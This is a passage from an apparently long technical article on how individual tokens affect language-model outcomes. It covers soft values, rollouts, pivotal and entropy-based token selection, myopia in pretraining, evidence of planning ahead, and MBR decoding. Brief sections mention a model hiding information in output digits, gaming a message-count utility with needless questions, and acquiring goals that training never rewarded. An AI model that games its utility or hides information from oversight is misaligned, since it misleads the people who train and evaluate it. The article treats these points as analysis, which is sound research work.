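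V(*s*) = λ ln Σ *r*(*a* | *s*) exp(V(*sa*)/λ), summed over all tokens *a*

With λ = 1 and the model's usual probabilities as the reference, "Yes" has a soft value of ln(0.7 × e^−9.1 + 0.3 × e^0.8) ≈ −0.4. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.68, close to the best continuation's 0.8, and with λ = 10 it is −5.0, closer to the average of −6.1.

With these soft values, each token *a* gets the probability *r*(*a* | *s*) × exp((V(*sa*) − V(*s*))/λ). When these probabilities are multiplied along a text, the intermediate values cancel, leaving *r*(text) × exp((U(text) − V(prompt))/λ), which is exactly the solution when the penalty applies to whole texts. So adjusting probabilities token by token gives the same result as adjusting them for whole texts if each token's score is its soft value.

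The first word has to be scored on the assumption that the same rule will choose the later words. With λ = 1, the soft values give "Yes" a probability of 0.27, and the advice to see an expert almost always follows it. If a designer scored "Yes" at −6.1 instead, its probability would be about 0.001, even though the rule would have made the rest of the reply safe.

The same cancellation also lets us estimate values. If a model has learned the optimal regularised rule, then λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a prefix and the reference model's probability equals the soft value of that prefix, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In *W2S-AlignTree*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this ratio from a weaker, preference-trained model and use it to score a stronger model's partial replies. Llama3-8B's average score on a summarisation task rose from 1.89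 to 2.19. The ratio is only a proxy, because it reflects how the weaker model would continue a prefix, and the stronger model may continue it differently.

### Which continuation to assume

To forecast what will happen after a word, an assessor should assume the policy that will actually run, including its temperature and length limit. If the assessor assumed the best continuation instead, "Yes" would look harmless even in a model that usually stops there. Ding and colleagues do pass the highest value found among the continuations back up the search tree, rather than the average, but this makes sense because their program searches for good continuations and will print the best reply it finds.

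Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a professor is the best person to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he would not in fact write it. A designer who controls the whole reply can avoid the dispute by comparing complete policies, and will find that "Yes" with the advice and "I" are equally good. The dispute returns when somebody else controls the later words, for example if an app cuts replies off after one sentence. The actualist answer is then safer, since the user will act on the text that appears.

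Training changes the policy, so values computed under the old policy go out of date. If a new policy picks, at every prefix, the token with the highest value under the old policy, it is at least as good as the old one everywhere. To see this, work back from the ends of texts: each such choice raises the value of the prefix before it or leaves it unchanged. In the mushroom example, the new policy opens with "I", but it has also learned to add the advice after "Yes", which raises the value of "Yes" from −6.1 to 0.8. Han and Hu point out that values can be out of date even without a training update, because the software that generates replies quickly and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same parameters. A common training objective also uses values from the old policy, so it guarantees improvement only while the new policy stays close to the old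 one.

### Estimating values with rollouts

A rollout is a complete continuation that a policy generates from a prefix. To estimate a token's value, one appends it to the prefix, generates *n* rollouts and averages their utilities. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the utilities divided by √*n*.

Suppose success has utility 1 and failure 0, and a reply succeeds about half the time. The standard deviation of the utility is then 0.5, and the difference between two tokens with *n* rollouts each has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). To detect a difference of 2 percentage points at two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, which requires 5,000 rollouts per token. A difference of 20 points requires only 50. Comparing two options at each position of a 500-token reply with 5,000 rollouts per option would take 5 million rollouts, or about 1.25 billion tokens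 if the average rollout has 250.

Rare disasters are harder still, because if one continuation in 1,000 is disastrous, 500 rollouts will include no disastrous continuation 61% of the time. But an assessor can avoid some of the noise. In the mushroom example, it can score each bare "Yes" at its expected utility of −9.1 instead of also drawing at random whether the mushroom was poisonous. Drawing the mushroom too would take about 32 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

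Such estimates usually take too much computation to make during training. Han and Hu explain that methods therefore often use the reward for the whole reply in place of each token's advantage. A token's advantage is its value minus the average value of the tokens the policy might choose at that point. In the mushroom example the average is −2.6, so "No" has an advantage of 2.6 even though its value is 0. The substitution is correct on average but noisy. When a reply that starts with "Yes" happens to end with the advice, "Yes" gets credit for the reply's success, although on average it is the worst of the three first words. This is one reason researchers want to know which tokens change the outcome.

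### Searching for pivotal tokens

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for pivotal tokens, those with an outsized effect on the chance of success. In one example, the researchers took a solution by GPT-4o to a mathematics problem that it solved 31% of the time. They used 529 rollouts to estimate the chance of success after each token, enough for a standard error of about 0.02, and marked each token that changed the chance by 0.2 or more. One was "negative", which made success likely, but greedy choice would have picked "product" instead, because the model gave "product" a probability of 0.66 and "negative" only 0.31. A later token with a probability of 0.12 made success uncertain again, while many other improbable tokens made little difference.

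To avoid testing every token, the search compares the chance of success at the start and end of a solution. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it splits the solution into shorter segments and repeats the comparison within each one, until a segment makes little difference or contains only one token. The search can miss a helpful token if a later token in the same segment does equal harm, but it finds every token that matters if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction.

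The researchers used the results to build training pairs. Each pair consists of two single tokens that could follow the same prefix, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Training on the whole solution would have rewarded the harmful token too. The pivotal tokens were often not mistakes. In one example, the model could validly cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn, but it was more likely to reach the answer if it cross-multiplied. A mathematician could have finished either way, so the difference in value came from the continuation policy.

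In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) look more broadly for forking tokens, where another probable token would have led to a very different outcome, whether better or worse. At each position of a text by GPT-3.5, they tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to detect abrupt changes in their distribution. Analyzing one text required about a million tokens, so they studied only 30 examples of each of seven tasks.

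Abrupt changes occurred in 63% of the texts about joining the last letters of four names, 32% and 43% of those answering two sets of factual questions, 27% and 30% of those solving two sets of mathematical word problems, 7% of the stories, and none of the texts about tracking a flipped coin. A text without an abrupt change could still have gone differently. In the coin task, the estimated chance of getting through a whole text without drawing a token that would have greatly shifted the likely answers averaged only 0.20.

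A fork doesn't always affect utility. "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" lead to different stories, but both may be good. In one word problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at a certain point and $504 if it didn't. Both answers were wrong, so this large fork had no effect on utility if only correctness counts. The 7% for stories also depends on how outcomes are defined. Each story had to finish with one of two supplied endings, and the researchers recorded only which one it reached, so a hotel story and a spaceship story with the same ending counted as the same outcome.

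### Uncertain tokens and important tokens

Since rollouts take a lot of compute, researchers have looked for signs of importance that take less. A popular one is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which can be calculated from probabilities the model already produces. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", and those with the lowest were often the ends of words or pieces of code. Wang and colleagues call the top fifth "forking tokens" because of the model's uncertainty at those tokens, not because they measured the tokens' effect on the answer.

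They then applied reinforcement learning to only the top fifth. Compared with training on every token, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 7.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points on the 2025 AIME, but made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other four-fifths worked much worse. These results show where training can easily change a model, which may not be where a change would matter most. Reinforcement learning needs varied samples to learn from, and if a model chooses a token almost every time, its samples contain few alternatives to compare, however much the choice matters.

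The importance of a choice between words depends on their probabilities and on how far apart their values are, but entropy depends only on the probabilities. If the synonyms "placed" and "put" each have a probability of 0.5 after "this sticker can be", the entropy is 0.69, enough to count as a forking token, although the two words have the same value. Suppose the mushroom reply opens with "No" 99% of the time and with a bare "Yes" 1% of the time. The entropy is only 0.06, but drawing "Yes" lowers the expected utility from 0 to −9.1.

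Connecting words behave much like synonyms. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) constructs an example in which, at one position, the choice of connecting word is open but the content that follows is almost settled, with an entropy of only 0.08. At another position, the connecting word is settled but the content has an entropy of 1.34. Token-level entropy combines both kinds of choice into a single number.

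Experiments that change tokens support this criticism. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions with the model's second choice and let the model finish greedily. They counted a token as causal if the answer changed between right and wrong. This test is crude because it relies on a single rollout. Over 500 solutions, ranking tokens by entropy identified far fewer of the causal ones than ranking them by how much the probabilities of the final answer shifted when a blank replaced the token. Entropy still helped in training. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.3 with equal credit for all tokens, 52.5 with extra credit for high-entropy tokens and 53.7 with credit based on the shift in the answer.

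Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, took 200 types of token on which a small model persistently disagreed with its larger teacher model, and banned each type in turn throughout the small model's replies. The ban lowered accuracy by at least one point for 3.5% of the types on a mathematics benchmark and for 1.5% on a test of following instructions. The size of the effect had almost no correlation with entropy, frequency or the amount of disagreement, but nearly all the effects were close to zero, which left little variation for entropy to correlate with. A ban also measures whether a word is replaceable, not whether a particular choice matters, because a model that can't write "So" can usually write something equivalent.

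Evidence also supports using entropy as one signal among several. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) multiplies entropy by how far a model's distribution at that position has moved from a reference model's. Of the tokens that scored in the top tenth, 72% were pivotal according to a judge model or a test of whether changing the token flipped the result, compared with 55% for movement alone and 15% for tokens picked at random. Where the model had moved far, the token was wrong 67% of the time if the model was certain and 23% if it was uncertain. Altering the top 5% of tokens lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, against 3.2 points for a random 5%. The comparison didn't include entropy alone, so it shows only that entropy helps to sort candidates that another signal has found.

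Low confidence is also a reasonable guide to where a program should branch to get varied attempts. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, generated the beginning of one solution greedily, found the position where the model was least confident, and drew 32 continuations from there. A majority vote over these was usually about as accurate as one over 32 solutions drawn from the start, and it used 3% to 30% fewer tokens. The method needs a position where continuations differ, and they rarely differ where the model is confident about the next token.

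Which tokens have high entropy also depends on the model's training. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) found in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that high-entropy tokens were mostly task-related words in models that had learned from worked explanations before reinforcement learning, and mostly general connectives such as "but" and "because" in models that had not. A list of important words made for one model may therefore not suit another.

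Estimates of how many tokens matter differ widely because researchers count different things:

| Study | What counts as important | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | An abrupt change in the likely outcomes | 0–63% of texts have at least one, depending on the task |
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy above 0.672 | 20% of tokens, by definition |
| Zhang and colleagues | A judge calls the token pivotal, or changing it flips the result | 15% of tokens |
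| Jiang and colleagues | A ban lowers accuracy by at least one point | 1.5–3.5% of 200 token types |

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty. Nearly all this work concerns problems with a checkable answer. Little is known about how many tokens matter in advice or conversation, because measuring this with rollouts requires a utility, and these tasks seldom have one.

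### Where the outcome should end

The recursion starts from the utility of a complete text, but a designer could assess the outcome earlier or later than that:

| Assess the outcome after | What the assessment leaves out |
|---|---|
| The token | Everything that follows, including the rest of the sentence |
| The sentence | Later warnings and corrections |
| The reply | The user's answer and the model's next reply |
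| The conversation | What the user does afterwards, and whether the advice was right |
| Events in the world | Nothing in principle, but many effects are impossible to trace |

The cut-off can change which word is best. Suppose the model could ask where the mushroom grew, and the trouble of answering takes 0.02 from the value to the user. Half the time, the answer shows that the mushroom is certainly edible, so the model can say "Yes" and the user gains 1. Otherwise the probability that it is edible falls to 0.8, and sending the user to an expert is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The question is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.83, slightly more than the 0.8 for "I". If the assessment stops at the end of the reply, the question is worth −0.02, and the model never asks it.

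Once the user can answer, the text that follows includes the user's words as well as the model's. The recursion then has to average over what the user might say, as in a decision tree with chance branches. A language model can simulate those answers, but real users may respond differently.

An early cut-off does no harm if the utility at that point already includes the expected value of what comes later. The designer's −9.1 for a bare "Yes", for example, accounts for the poisoning that happens after the reply ends. A cut-off does harm when a convenient measurement replaces the expected value. A user's thanks at the end of the conversation would count in favour of the deadly reply, because symptoms of death cap poisoning usually begin at least six hours after the meal.

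Later outcomes are also harder to estimate. More chance events come between the word and the outcome, so rollouts are noisier, and it is hard to measure what eventually happened to users. A mistake in the utility can also do more damage over a longer period. If the utility counted the number of messages in a conversation, the model could increase it by asking needless questions. Some designers of sequential decisions reduce such problems by discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. This is hard to justify for text, because a poisoning is just as bad when the reply that caused it was long. Han and Hu use no discount.

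### Whether the token is the right unit

A token is arguably too small to count as a decision. Nobody deliberates over the second half of "mushroom", and people usually know roughly what they want to say before they choose the words. Bigelow and colleagues observe that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. They suggest that models may decide what to say as they go along, though showing how far ahead a trained network plans would take separate evidence. Researchers who study reasoning often use a unit larger than the token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the sentence, and tests individual tokens by how much they contribute to their own sentence and the text just after it.

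If the values are exact, the choice of unit doesn't affect the result. The value of a token under the best continuation is the utility of the best complete reply that starts with it. Choosing the highest-valued token at every step therefore produces the same reply as comparing all complete replies, apart from ties. Some tokens, such as the second half of "mushroom", have only one sensible option, so treating them as decisions doesn't change the result.

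The choice of unit affects how many rollouts are needed to estimate the values. If a 500-token reply has 25 sentences, comparing two options for each sentence takes 250,000 rollouts at 5,000 per option, one-twentieth of the number needed for tokens. Ding and colleagues let their search extend a reply by one token or by a longer chunk, and point out that longer chunks make the tree shallower but give less control. For example, if a useful sentence has a 1% chance of appearing each time a sentence is sampled, a program that chooses among ten sampled sentences will have it available less than 10% of the time, whereas a program that chooses token by token could steer towards it.

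A method can use different units in different places. The Phi-4 search starts with a whole solution and narrows down to single tokens only where the chance of success changes. It uses few rollouts on passages that don't affect that chance, and it can still find a single word, such as "negative", that determines the result.

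## How far a trained predictor looks ahead

A designer who assigns utilities to whole replies usually starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. That training gives the model credit for some later outcomes but not others. Researchers often call these limits "myopia", or short-sightedness, but they use the word for several different properties.

### Three kinds of myopia

The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes cognitive myopia, value myopia and consequence-blindness. A model with cognitive myopia computes nothing about the future. A model with value myopia may think ahead, but only to predict the next token better, because accuracy on later tokens does not count. Training is consequence-blind if it gives no credit for the effects of the model's own outputs on later text or the world.

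| Property | What is missing | Does pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Any computation about the future | No |
| Value myopia | Credit for accuracy on later tokens | No, in the usual network design |
| Consequence-blindness | Credit for the effects of the chosen token | Yes, as long as the training text is fixed |

Pretraining discourages cognitive myopia because thinking ahead can improve the next prediction. For instance, working out how the opponent would reply helps predict a strong chess player's move. The post also cites evidence against value myopia. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, which are useful later in the sentence but not for predicting the next word, which is probably "is".

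### A model with three parts

In the discussion of *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld gives a toy model that shows how training can reward later accuracy and still be consequence-blind. The data are triples (*x*, *z*₁, *z*₂), which we can think of as a prefix and the two tokens that follow it. The model has three parts:

*y* = f(*x*)

prediction of *z*₁ = g₁(*y*)

prediction of *z*₂ = g₂(*y*, *z*₁)

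The part f interprets the prefix, and g₁ and g₂ use its result to predict *z*₁ and *z*₂. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce errors in predicting *z*₁, and f and g₂ to reduce errors in predicting *z*₂. During training, g₂ always receives the *z*₁ from the data, whatever g₁ predicted.

So training adjusts f to improve both predictions. If f is too small to compute everything useful for both, training balances the two, and when *z*₁ is easy to predict, f will mostly compute things that help with *z*₂. This is why the model as a whole is not value-myopic.

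But training does not reward g₁ for making *z*₂ easier to predict. Suppose *z*₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After 0, *z*₂ is always 0, and after 1 it is one of four equally likely values. If g₁ assigns the true probabilities, the expected log loss is 0.69 nats for *z*₁ and 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69 nats for *z*₂. If g₁ instead gives 0 a probability of 0.9, the loss on *z*₁ rises to 1.20 nats, while the loss on *z*₂ stays at 0.69 because *z*₁ is still 1 in half the training texts. Text generated by the model would be more predictable, with an average uncertainty about *z*₂ of 0.14 nats, but training does not measure this.

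Oesterheld's other example is about passing on information. Let *x* be 10, *z*₁ the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and *z*₂ the eleventh, 89, and suppose g₂ is too small to compute 89 by itself. g₁ could write 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that g₂ only has to add 34 and 55. Training removes this trick because the extra digits make the prediction of *z*₁ wrong, and g₂ receives a plain 55 from the data anyway.

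Similarly, the best prediction for "Yes" in the mushroom example stays at 0.45 regardless of whether the text after it is easy to predict or a reader who believes it ends up in hospital.

### Whether later accuracy costs the next token

Most language models are transformers, which compute numbers called activations at each position in the text. Later positions use these activations through a mechanism called attention, so training to reduce the error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. A stop-gradient makes training value-myopic by blocking this adjustment, but later positions can still use the earlier activations.

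*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an informal experiment of this kind at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compared four ordinary transformers with four that had stop-gradients, at sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same data, with training settings tuned separately for each design. The stop-gradients hurt performance only a little at the smallest size and more at larger sizes. The post gives no figures and describes the work as preliminary and not strong evidence.

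*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a network computes something for later use even though it doesn't help now, from "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps now also turns out to be useful later. On an artificial task that required a network to prepare values in advance, ordinary training succeeded and training with stop-gradients failed almost completely. The difference was small on English text, where a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a log loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with stop-gradients. The same network without access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context.

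The post also makes the stronger claim that models "can and will" sacrifice accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy later. Commenters asked whether a network of unlimited capacity would do this, and those who replied thought it would not, since it could do both jobs fully. The disagreement is therefore about how much a network of limited size gives up. To estimate this, Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 to concentrate on the next token while using the ordinary model's activations from earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Further training of larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, suggested that pre-caching matters more as models grow, which agrees with the informal experiment but doesn't have to mean that larger models sacrifice more accuracy on the next token.

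*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates the two jobs by adding an extra step after every token. One step stores information for later positions, and the other predicts the next token. This lowered the log loss by 0.042 in a 53-million-parameter model and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion, but part of the gain comes from the extra computation. The separated model beat a control that had the extra step but used it for both jobs by about 0.02 at all five sizes, so the larger gain in larger models comes from the extra step, not from the separation. Both papers suggest that combining the two jobs makes prediction slightly worse, although their figures measure somewhat different things.

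A stop-gradient also doesn't remove every reason for a network to compute things that are useful only later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a computation helps with the next token in one place, the network will tend to perform it elsewhere too, where it may help only with later tokens. They trained a network on random games of the board game Othello and examined how it came to represent squares that had no effect on the next legal moves. Shared parameters had more influence than errors at later positions (95% intervals of 2.93 to 9.91 and 0.55 to 3.05 on their measure), and a stop-gradient would have blocked only the influence of the later errors.

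### Planning a rhyme or an answer

These experiments concern what training encourages. To find out whether a finished model plans, researchers look for a representation of a later word and then change it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires the representation both to cause the model to write the later word (forward planning) and to shape the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning). Reading the later word off the activations is not enough, because that would also be possible with a model that merely counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

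The best-known example of looking ahead comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which is evidence that the model planned backward from the rhyme.

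In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 opening lines from ten groups of rhyming words. For a pair of groups, they computed the average difference in activations between the two sets of lines, scaled it up slightly, and added it at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. Except for those that rhymed worst, the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, one model changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

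The researchers tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the final word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme group more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. They also used 500 questions whose answers begin with a vowel or a consonant. For example, steering a model at the question mark from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This happened in all 23 models. The effects on rhyming were generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

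Hanna and Ameisen found that the ability to plan ahead changed more sharply with size in five Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its representation of the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening such representations in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

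Their results on couplets gave less support for planning. Changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The change also altered words in the middle of the second line, but these did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. With the change still applied, a model completed the rhyme equally often from its original wording and from the altered wording. In most cases, the model seemed to rhyme by retrieving the first line's final sound near the end of the second line. Only a minority of cases showed local planning, for phrases such as "in the night".

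The two tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen keep pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measure whether the wording helps, which may leave little for the wording to add. Maar and colleagues remove both the push and the first line, so their test can detect a weaker influence.

### Where the plan is

Changing the last word's activations doesn't show whether the model plans the rhyme there or looks back at the word later, when it produces the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore examined the line break, where a model could store a rhyme before it starts the second line. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at that point, and these worked better in larger models. In ordinary text, similar classifiers predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

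They then copied activations from a poem with a different rhyme into the original poem, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme:

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. In the others, a classifier could read the rhyme there, but it had almost no effect on what they wrote, so a successful classifier is poor evidence of a plan. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B largely to five attention heads, which move information between positions. The test used five pairs of poems, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the models is too large to be an accident of sampling.

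Smaller models can also reach a good ending without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Representations of "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model appears to have improvised. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. In one program that sorted pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it already represented the "1" that would select that element. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a different method and also found plans that mostly covered the next few tokens.

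These results show that some models plan a short way ahead on some tasks. But the models tested are far smaller than the best current ones, and most of the tests involve one word whose position is easy to predict, so we can infer little from them about how far ahead a current model plans an argument or a piece of advice.

### A plan without a stake in the outcome

A model can plan far ahead without assigning utility to the effects of its text. A writer who is about to write "accountant" writes "an" first, so a model that anticipates the noun predicts the article better, and log loss on the article is enough to reward that anticipation. Poets choose words that lead to a rhyme, and a model can learn to do the same because it is learning to predict poets.

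A model trained on many careful replies about mushrooms might represent "ask an expert" before it writes "I". That plan would serve the user, but the model might have it simply because careful replies usually give that advice. After a prefix typical of reckless replies, the same ability could help the model plan towards "Yes, enjoy".

To test whether a model has a utility for consequences, an experimenter would have to change a text's consequences without changing which words are likely, and see whether the model's choice changed. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions came closer to this than the rhyming experiments do, and showed no such change.

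Consequence-blind training doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour either. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a model predicting what power-seeking people write will produce power-seeking text, though that text serves the goals of the person it depicts. Training might also produce a model with goals that the training objective never rewarded.

### When consequence-blindness breaks down

The argument that pretraining is consequence-blind assumes the model's choices don't affect its training text. That assumption fails when a model learns from its own output. In the mushroom example, if the developers generate new training text at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "Yes" rises from 45% to 55%. If the next model learns this distribution perfectly and the developers repeat the process, the share rises to 71%. In each round, the training text is fixed and log loss rewards only accurate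 prediction, but the model's choices still change what later models learn.

Commenters on the post questioned whether training on another model's output has the same effect. Text from an unrelated model is just more data, so there is no loop. The case is harder if the model can recognise the text as its own or as that of a close copy, because its prediction is then also evidence about what it is predicting. The post reports that larger models often notice that they are generating text. Several commenters were sceptical and asked for a reproducible experiment.

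Predictions can also help make themselves true. Suppose banks in a certain position have failed 20% of the time when nobody published a forecast. A consequence-blind model forecasts 0.2. If depositors read this and withdraw their money, the true probability might rise to 0.4, making the forecast wrong because it ignored its own effect. A developer could instead train the model on what happens after publication. But suppose a forecast of 0.05 would reassure depositors and make the true probability 0.05, while a forecast of 0.95 would cause a panic and make it 0.95. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected log loss of 0.20 nats, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank likely to survive.

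Reinforcement learning on whole replies removes consequence-blindness more directly, because a token gets credit for the text that follows it. In the toy model, if developers rewarded the model for generating texts with an easily predicted *z*₂, training would favour choosing 0 for *z*₁. A later comment on the post makes this point about o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, whose written reasoning affects its answer. Arguments that rely on consequence-blindness therefore apply to the pretraining of current chat models but not to the finished systems.

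Training still credits a word only for its effects up to the final reward. If a reward model scores a finished reply about a mushroom, what happens to the user afterwards doesn't affect that score.

Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan because the corpus always supplies the correct earlier words. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees "an" at the next step. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own "a", and the mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

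### Predicting a summary of the future

Developers can also make a model look further ahead, without rewarding consequences, by training it to predict more of the text already in the corpus. Some current models learn to predict several tokens at once. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to also predict a summary of the later text. One version of the summary records which tokens appear in a stretch of that text. Another uses the internal state of a second model that reads the text backwards.

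The first test of the idea used a graph in which several paths lead away from one starting point. The model has to write out the path that reaches a given end. During ordinary training it is given the correct path so far, so it can find almost every next step by looking up the previous step in a list of connections. Only the first step requires working out where each path leads, and the model gets very little training on that. Ordinary training did poorly on new graphs, and so did training to predict one extra token. With two paths of length 6 or 8, training to predict which tokens would appear later gave perfect accuracy.

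A list of all later tokens is less useful when many of them are irrelevant. In a second artificial task, the later text contained several unrelated groups of items. The list sped up learning only when there were few groups, but the backward-reading model's summary helped whether there were few or many, probably because it kept mainly what was relevant to the next token.

Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For mathematics and programming, the scores below give the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts:

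| Benchmark | Next token only | One extra token | Learned summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

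The learned summary did better than ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but the difference on MATH is within the margin of error, and ordinary training did better on GSM8K. At 3 billion parameters, the gains were small or absent except on GSM8K. The method needs about twice the computation, because developers must also train the backward-reading model. The main comparison gave every method the same text but not the same computation, so it doesn't show that the method is the best use of the extra computation. The method is more attractive when text is scarce. In a test with only 50 billion different tokens, repeated 20 times, every method that predicted more of the future did better on average than ordinary training.

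In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) use another method to make a model look further ahead. At selected positions, the model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps before it chooses a token. During training, they compare these steps with the next few tokens of the real text. On mazes, Sudoku and a set of logical questions, the model did substantially better than the alternatives they tested.

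In both methods, the later text is fixed before the model predicts anything. Training can therefore teach a model to predict further ahead in its corpus, including in texts where a confident "Yes" about a mushroom leads to a poisoning, without training it to choose a different word.

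## Utility as shared meaning and as being understood

Exact matching gives a paraphrase no credit, however close its meaning. Synonym sets reduce this problem for single words, but two replies can have the same meaning with hardly a word in common. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding therefore compares whole replies. It defines a reply's utility as its similarity in meaning to the correct reply. Since the correct reply is unknown, MBR averages this similarity over all the replies the model might give.

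### Choosing the reply most like the others

Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, present the rule as a direct use of expected utility. If u(*h*, *y*) is the similarity of a candidate *h* to a reply *y*, then

EU(*h*) = Σ P(*y* | prompt) × u(*h*, *y*), summed over all replies *y*

Suppose a visitor asks for the quickest way to the airport. Reply A is "Take the bus", with probability 0.4. Replies B and B′ are "The train is quickest" and "You'll get there fastest by train", with probability 0.3 each. B and B′ have a similarity of 0.9, and A has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them.

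| Reply chosen | A is right (0.4) | B is right (0.3) | B′ is right (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.61 |

A is the most probable reply, but it loses because B and B′ are paraphrases and each raises the other's score. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann show in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) that choosing the most probable reply is the special case in which a reply gets no credit for its paraphrases. A search for the most probable text can also return an empty reply. MBR helps avoid this because good replies resemble one another but not an empty one.

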